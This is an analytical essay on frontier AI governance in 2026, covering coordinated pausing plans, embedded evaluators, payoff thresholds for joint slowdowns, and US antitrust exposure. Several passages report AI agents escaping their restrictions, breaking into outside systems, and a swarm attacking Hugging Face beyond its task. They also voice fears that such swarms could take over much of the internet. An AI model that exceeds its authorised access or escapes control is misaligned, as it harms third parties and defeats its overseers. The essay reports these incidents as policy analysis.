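The technology industry objects that overlapping laws leave companies unsure which standard applies. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

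The objection is much weaker for the most powerful models. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, finds the three state laws very similar apart from the audits and sees a national standard emerging from them. New York brought its law closer to California's before the New York law took effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). All three states also let a developer meet some or all of its duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Most of the remaining confusion comes from the developers' own plans, because each developer can define an adequate test differently. A single federal law that copied SB 53 would not solve that problem.

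The objection about fixed costs is harder to dismiss. If plans, reports and audits cost $5 million a year, they take 1 per cent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million and 0.01 per cent from one that earns $50 billion. Axios reports that critics fear large companies, which already have the lawyers and security staff, will end up with rules that keep newcomers out. Suspicion is reasonable when the leading firms design their own supervisor, particularly one they would also pay for.

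The state laws address this by exempting smaller companies from the main duties, and their $500 million revenue threshold protects most start-ups. But it also exempts a company that has raised billions and trained a very powerful model but has little revenue. In the weakest-link version of the six-week case, one such company would spoil the result for everyone who tested. Anthropic's framework would also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, whatever they earn. That would close most of the gap without burdening small start-ups, though a well-funded newcomer would face the same audits as the companies it is trying to catch.

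## Pledges to slow AI development together, and competition law

In September 2026 the heads of several leading developers called for slowing AI development itself, not just for testing. Slowing down is a greater sacrifice for a firm than six weeks of testing, because a firm that tests still has a finished model to sell afterwards, while one that trains more slowly than its rivals may fall behind on every later model too. Suppose that a firm that slows down alone loses 5 instead of earning nothing, and the other payoffs stay as in the six-week case, where a firm that alone skips testing earns 6. The belief threshold then rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

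Rivals would also find it harder to notice a breach. Everyone can see a model release, but *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions.

### A plan for stopping together

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, which they published in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It has five steps:

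1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
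5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Firms give up nothing under this plan until someone finds a danger. By contrast, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023 asked every developer to stop its largest training runs for six months, whatever its tests showed. No developer stopped. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. That may be right, but developers who thought the danger remote, or who were in a prisoner's dilemma, would have ignored the letter even if they had expected the others to stop.

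The plan's third step makes it burdensome, because each developer must pause for other developers' failures as well as its own. Suppose there are six developers, and each has a 5 per cent chance in a given year that one of its models fails. A developer that pauses only for its own failures pauses in one year out of 20. If every failure stops all six, it pauses in about one year out of four. It can do little to pause less often except make its own models safer or test them less thoroughly, so a developer that suspects its model would fail has a reason to avoid testing it.

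Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip the tests, and suggest protected channels for whistleblowers or an outside body with the right to read documents and interview staff. They don't define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop. As a result, two firms that both intend to keep the agreement could still disagree about whether one of them had broken it.

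Four versions of the plan to slow AI development together require firms to believe different things about each other. Felstead assesses the risk that each version would break American competition law.

| Version | What makes firms stop | What a firm needs to believe before it stops | Risk under competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | Each firm's own decision | The public will press its rivals as hard as it presses the firm | Low, because there is no agreement |
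| Formal agreement | A promise among developers | Rivals will admit their failures and keep their word | High, because competitors agree to restrict supply |
| Shared auditor | Each firm's separate contract with the same auditor | The auditor will find the failures, and every serious rival has signed | Lower, but one firm's failure still stops another's products |
| Law | A legal duty | The state will enforce the duty, and firms beyond its reach will not race ahead | Largely absent |

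Many specialists think that developers ought to behave this way. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98 per cent agreed that developers should test for dangerous abilities, and 93 per cent agreed that they should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous ones. These answers could support a normative expectation, but a manager cannot learn from them whether her rivals would pause.

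### The letter, the essay and the replies

In June 2026, Anthropic stated a condition that matches the definition of conditional compliance almost word for word. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, it wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". It wanted several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check the others.

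In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research. The statement may have helped end pluralistic ignorance by showing some managers that people at rival companies shared their worries, but the signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

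On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for changing his mind about slowing AI development, which he had thought made little sense in 2023. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their task. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

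Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he made no such commitment about pace.

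His competitors replied the same day. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman wrote, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right but gave no details, according to *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic sobre riscos* (2026). Hassabis also expressed support. The next day, Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed a slowdown on the condition that it was not controlled by a handful of organisations, Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports.

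The executives wrote in public, so within a day it was common knowledge that the heads of four competing developers approved of slowing down. But only the promises about evaluators gave them a definite action to expect from one another. President Trump then rejected the idea of slowing down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Developers therefore had little reason to expect his administration to force reluctant rivals to slow down soon.

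### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators address the problem that outsiders can't see inside a data centre. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them.

Evaluators could make a slowdown easier to sustain by exposing secret breaches. Suppose two firms have agreed to slow down. A firm earns 8 in a round when it complies and 10 when it secretly speeds up, but if the breach is discovered, both firms race from then on. If rivals discover one secret breach in ten, the slowdown is self-enforcing only if the discount factor is at least 0.8. If evaluators expose nine in ten, a discount factor of 0.31 is enough.

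That benefit depends on rivals hearing about the breach. An evaluator who reports it only to the company's directors may make the company safer but gives competitors no more reason to trust it. Evaluators therefore need permission to tell outsiders whether a company is keeping a promise, even if they keep its technical secrets.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised both companies for the commitment but thought that neither was giving evaluators as much access as employees have. He attributed this mainly to the companies' wish to protect intellectual property. If he is right, evaluators may see most of a company's work and still miss an important project.

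Others doubt the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received some funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. None of this shows that either evaluator has hidden anything. But a rival deciding whether to slow down would have to trust a report Anthropic had paid for, much as medieval traders would have had to trust a judge their debtors could pay.

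OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic is still the clearest case in 2026 of one developer's commitment leading directly to another's. The commitment was relatively undemanding, since a company with evaluators on site can train and release models as fast as before.

### What rivals did during the pauses

OpenAI had stopped some work before the exchange in September. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned run of this training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Each company had just disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems, so each had a reason to pause independently, although the pauses may look coordinated.

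OpenAI paused again in September, after agents had again escaped their restrictions. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects in one security drive. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

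OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay and two days after the escape that led to OpenAI's pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a post hostile to Amodei, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google rolled out between mid-October and 18 November.

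In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its own next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the time to move dozens of engineers from improving models' abilities to security and safety, begin moving more than 100 others, and fix over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay.

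He called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could use up half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued smaller experiments, and Amodei expected these to recover part of the lost time.

| Restraint | Reason the company gave | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks without some training | To strengthen its controls | Anthropic paused some work too, after break-ins by its own models |
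| OpenAI, September: no training or evaluation of its most capable models, and a shelved release | Safety and security work | Google announced Gemini 4 |
| Anthropic, November to January: pretraining delayed, some releases on hold | Protecting the model from theft and improving its behaviour | Google released Gemini 4 Neon; OpenAI proposed shared limits |

Google must have begun training the models it released long before the others paused, so the releases aren't evidence that it took advantage of the pauses. By November, the public would have seen little sign of whether a rival had sped up its training in response to OpenAI's September pause or quietly slowed down.

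The pauses are also poor evidence of a norm. Each company stopped to deal with its own problems, and neither made its stop conditional on anyone else's. A company that would have paused regardless of what its rivals did is not following a norm in Bicchieri's sense. OpenAI's statement of 30 November suggests that it did care what its rivals were doing. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether they followed comparable standards. It had therefore paused without the empirical expectation that would make further pauses easier to justify.

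### What would count as a breach

Expectations can sustain a rule only if firms can tell when someone has broken it. Most of the year's statements give firms little basis for judging that.

| Statement | Depends on rivals? | Who can check it? | What would clearly break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June: it expects to slow down if the others verifiably do | Yes | Nobody, until the others stop | Carrying on after a verified stop by the others |
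| Anthropic and OpenAI, September: they will admit embedded evaluators | No, though OpenAI was matching Anthropic | The evaluators | Shutting them out; partial access is open to argument |
| Musk, September: Amodei is right | It contains no commitment | Nobody | Nothing |
| OpenAI, September: training stays paused until it is confident in its safeguards | No | OpenAI | Hardly anything, since OpenAI judges its own confidence |
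| Anthropic, November: pretraining will wait until January | No | Anthropic | Starting before January |
| Anthropic, November: a new frontier model will not help develop more capable ones for 14 days | No | Anthropic, and possibly its evaluators | Using the model for such work sooner |

Altman wrote on 14 September that progress would remain fast but ought to be slower than it could be. No outsider can check such a promise, because nobody sees how fast the company would otherwise have gone. He also wrote that older safety policies focused on finished models, whereas the danger now arises during training. OpenAI therefore writes a safety case before each training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. If Altman is right about the danger, the most important rules will concern training, which rivals see less of than any other part of the work.

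Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* applies the same objection to Anthropic's delay. No one outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. It told investors that it had chosen to postpone pretraining a new model for more than a month, and warned that safety measures could make it fall behind competitors. The prospectus carries some weight as evidence because a company that misstates facts in one risks lawsuits from its shareholders. For this reason Tech Trenches, a severe critic of Anthropic, accepts that the delay was probably real. A developer could make its pauses more believable by disclosing them in documents where the law already punishes false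 statements.

OpenAI instead proposed a common measure of progress. In their statement of 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise those limits as safeguards improve. Developers would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI promised to publish its figures. Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a shared measure. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist finds perplexity hard to compare between developers, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal does not specify who would verify the figures and includes no consequence for crossing a limit early.

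The history of arms control suggests that rivals struggle to agree on limits they cannot verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but not underground, where they could not reliably do so. Amodei has cited the later SALT agreements as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI, but those agreements limited missiles, which satellites could count. Developers have no comparable way to measure how fast a rival's AI is improving, so a rule about inputs or waiting periods is easier to check, though also easier to evade.

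### Why Amodei turned to legislation

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. A public agency or a licensed outsider could block a model's training or release. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and an agency could extend the wait. He argues that only a law could ensure every company complied.

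He had already made part of this argument in September, when he wrote that regulation also reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". This matters because, as in the weakest-link game, developers gain little from agreeing among themselves if a single one that keeps racing can cause the disaster or take the market. In the summer of 2026, no leading developer could have been sure that all its rivals would join an agreement. A law would let each developer rely on the state instead of on its least cooperative rival, provided the state enforced it.

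The law would still not bind developers in China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* draws on a two-player model of an AI race in which one possible outcome, called Subversion, has the leader pause while the follower sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to think a catastrophe would hurt it more, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei wants to restrict China's chips so that America can slow down without falling behind. The model suggests that sharing evidence about dangerous incidents may do more than restricting chips to make a Chinese slowdown self-enforcing. The model's payoffs are hypothetical, however, and fewer chips would at least slow the sprint.

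OpenAI's November statement relied on agreement among developers and gave governments no specific role. Such an agreement could take effect sooner than a law, but each signatory would again have to guess what the others would do when the limits began to hurt them.

### Self-interest and timidity

In August, before Amodei published either of his essays on pace, the investor David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* The DMV is the office that issues American driving licences, and it is known for queues and paperwork. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues more fully that slowing down would protect large incumbents from newcomers and from developers who give their models away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for market share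 is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

The critics have a point about incentives. If every developer slows by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead and the others have less time to overtake it. That would explain why Anthropic might favour a slowdown. By the same reasoning, companies further behind should resist one. Musk endorsed the essay even though his company was behind, but he gave up nothing by doing so.

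Self-interest alone does not discredit a rule, since every firm in an assurance game complies because it expects to gain. It matters more whether the rule would also bind the company proposing it. Embedded evaluators and a 60-day wait would bind Anthropic, and the wait would most disadvantage whichever developer had the best model for AI research. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it.

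Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Mowshowitz points out that the main developers already test their models before release, so a law requiring tests would change little unless somebody could act on bad results. He expects a company could write a risk assessment that met the law's wording and revealed nothing. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined it. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, so his answer would help predict Anthropic's behaviour. If his only objection is feasibility, expecting other developers to comply could win Anthropic over, but that expectation would make no difference if he thinks a pause is undesirable even when everyone joins.

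Tech Trenches doubts that the delay hurt Anthropic much. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and went public ten days later. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought, but it is consistent with the critics' claim that Anthropic postponed something customers would not miss for months.

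### When reassurance becomes evidence

American competition law makes it riskier for developers to reassure each other that they will slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. It does not forbid parallel conduct, so two developers can each decide to slow down, even if each has noticed that the other is doing so. But they may break the law if they agree to slow down together. A firm in an assurance game wants its rival to promise to slow down before it does so itself, and that promise can later help prove an agreement.

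Courts can find that competitors conspired without a signed contract. In the 1930s, the manager of two chains of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. He named all eight at the top of every letter, so each knew that the others had received the same request. The distributors went along, and in 1939, in *Interstate Circuit v. United States*, the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had conspired, although there was no direct evidence that they had spoken to each other about it. The list of names gave each distributor reason to expect the others to go along, as a promise made with both rivals in the room did for the developers in the six-week case.

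A public offer to cooperate with competitors can be legally risky even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC settled charges against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had described on a public call with investors how the company would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. The FTC can challenge such invitations under the FTC Act without proving an agreement. Anthropic's offer to slow down if others did was also conditional, though its stated purpose was safety and it did not mention prices.

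Felstead explains why a joint slowdown is particularly exposed to challenge under competition law. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, under which they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, without hearing any justification, including agreements to limit output. A promise by competitors to stop developing or releasing products looks like an agreement of this kind. Features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as notification, verification and a penalty for defectors, would also prove its terms.

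Suppose that, in the six-week case where a lone skipper earns 6, each firm expects competition lawsuits to cost it 1 on average if both wait. Waiting together then earns 7 instead of 8, and the belief threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.75. If the expected cost is above 2, a firm does better to release its model even when it is certain that its rival will wait, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Successful plaintiffs can claim triple damages, so even a small chance of losing may raise the expected cost that far.

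### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their central claim, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, is that the companies restrained competition by "publicly agreeing" to slow down together.

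As Huamani reports, the plaintiffs rely mainly on the essay and the replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day, and they trace the coordination to the July statement. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the companies progress more slowly than they would under competition. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption. American courts have long protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would benefit them.

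The evidence that makes it hard to find a norm in the events of 2026 also makes the plaintiffs' case harder. Musk did not promise to do anything in his brief reply. Two of the four companies paused work, but each can point to its own security failures as the reason, and the delays all differed in kind and length. Subscribers also have to show that the agreement harmed them, even though the companies kept releasing new models. But the executives replied to a proposal for coordination publicly and within hours, in language that expressed agreement. The plaintiffs may find it easier to argue that these replies amounted to accepting an invitation than to show what anyone did as a result.

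SpaceXAI asked to separate its part of the case and invoked arbitration, which would take the dispute out of court. In October the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge denied the request to separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether any such agreement was illegal.

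### Common tests, common delays and safety as a defence

Competitors can usually agree on technical standards with less legal risk than on how much to produce. If developers adopt the same test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, each can still release its model as soon as it passes, and customers can compare results. Courts would probably judge such an agreement under the rule of reason. Companies can still break the law by using standards to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit that, with others, had packed a safety association's annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of a fire code.

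The six-week rule lies somewhere in between. Under a list of required tests, a developer that learns to test faster can release sooner, whereas a fixed wait delays every product by the same amount and so looks more like a limit on output. Lawyers would therefore prefer that developers agree on tests. But rivals can check a date more easily than the quality of a test, so they would find it harder to trust each other to keep an agreement on tests, even though it is legally safer.

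Developers would naturally defend a slowdown by arguing that racing is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and an industry could not decide otherwise.

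The precedent is a serious obstacle but may not decide the question for AI. The engineers' ban applied to simple and complicated projects alike, while a pause under Alaga and Schuett's plan would begin only after a model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead adds that the worst harms would fall on people who never bought the product, which might make a court more sympathetic. He thinks a company's lawyers could still reasonably advise against joining, since the company might spend years in court even if it eventually won.

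### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei and Altman disagree about how far developers can go without government help. Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate between developers or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before it began giving the public confidence. According to Infobae, *Wired* had reported that OpenAI had recently asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break the law.

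Both can be right about different actions. A developer can admit evaluators, delay its own training or publish its safety cases without anyone's permission, and Altman proposed starting with these actions. Agreeing with competitors on how fast they will all progress, which is Amodei's second step, carries a much greater legal risk.

A waiver from the executive branch would give only partial protection. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge an arrangement, but that assurance does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the four subscribers could have sued anyway. Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, should explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. Such guidance would help a court and might reassure the companies' lawyers,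 but private plaintiffs could still sue.

Congress could do more by exempting a slowdown from competition law. The exemption would have to go further than the protection Congress gave in 2004 to organisations that write technical standards. If these organisations notify the government, courts judge their standards work by the rule of reason and award only actual damages, but the law does not protect the companies taking part. Senator Josh Hawley has said that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because he fears they would use it to collude.

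Felstead also wants any exemption to be narrow, for much the same reason, but he prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at defined danger thresholds. A company that obeys such a law is not conspiring with its competitors, so it needs no exemption, and it no longer needs promises from them. Developers would face more legal risk if they agreed among themselves to adopt the limits OpenAI proposed in November than if Congress imposed those limits on all of them.
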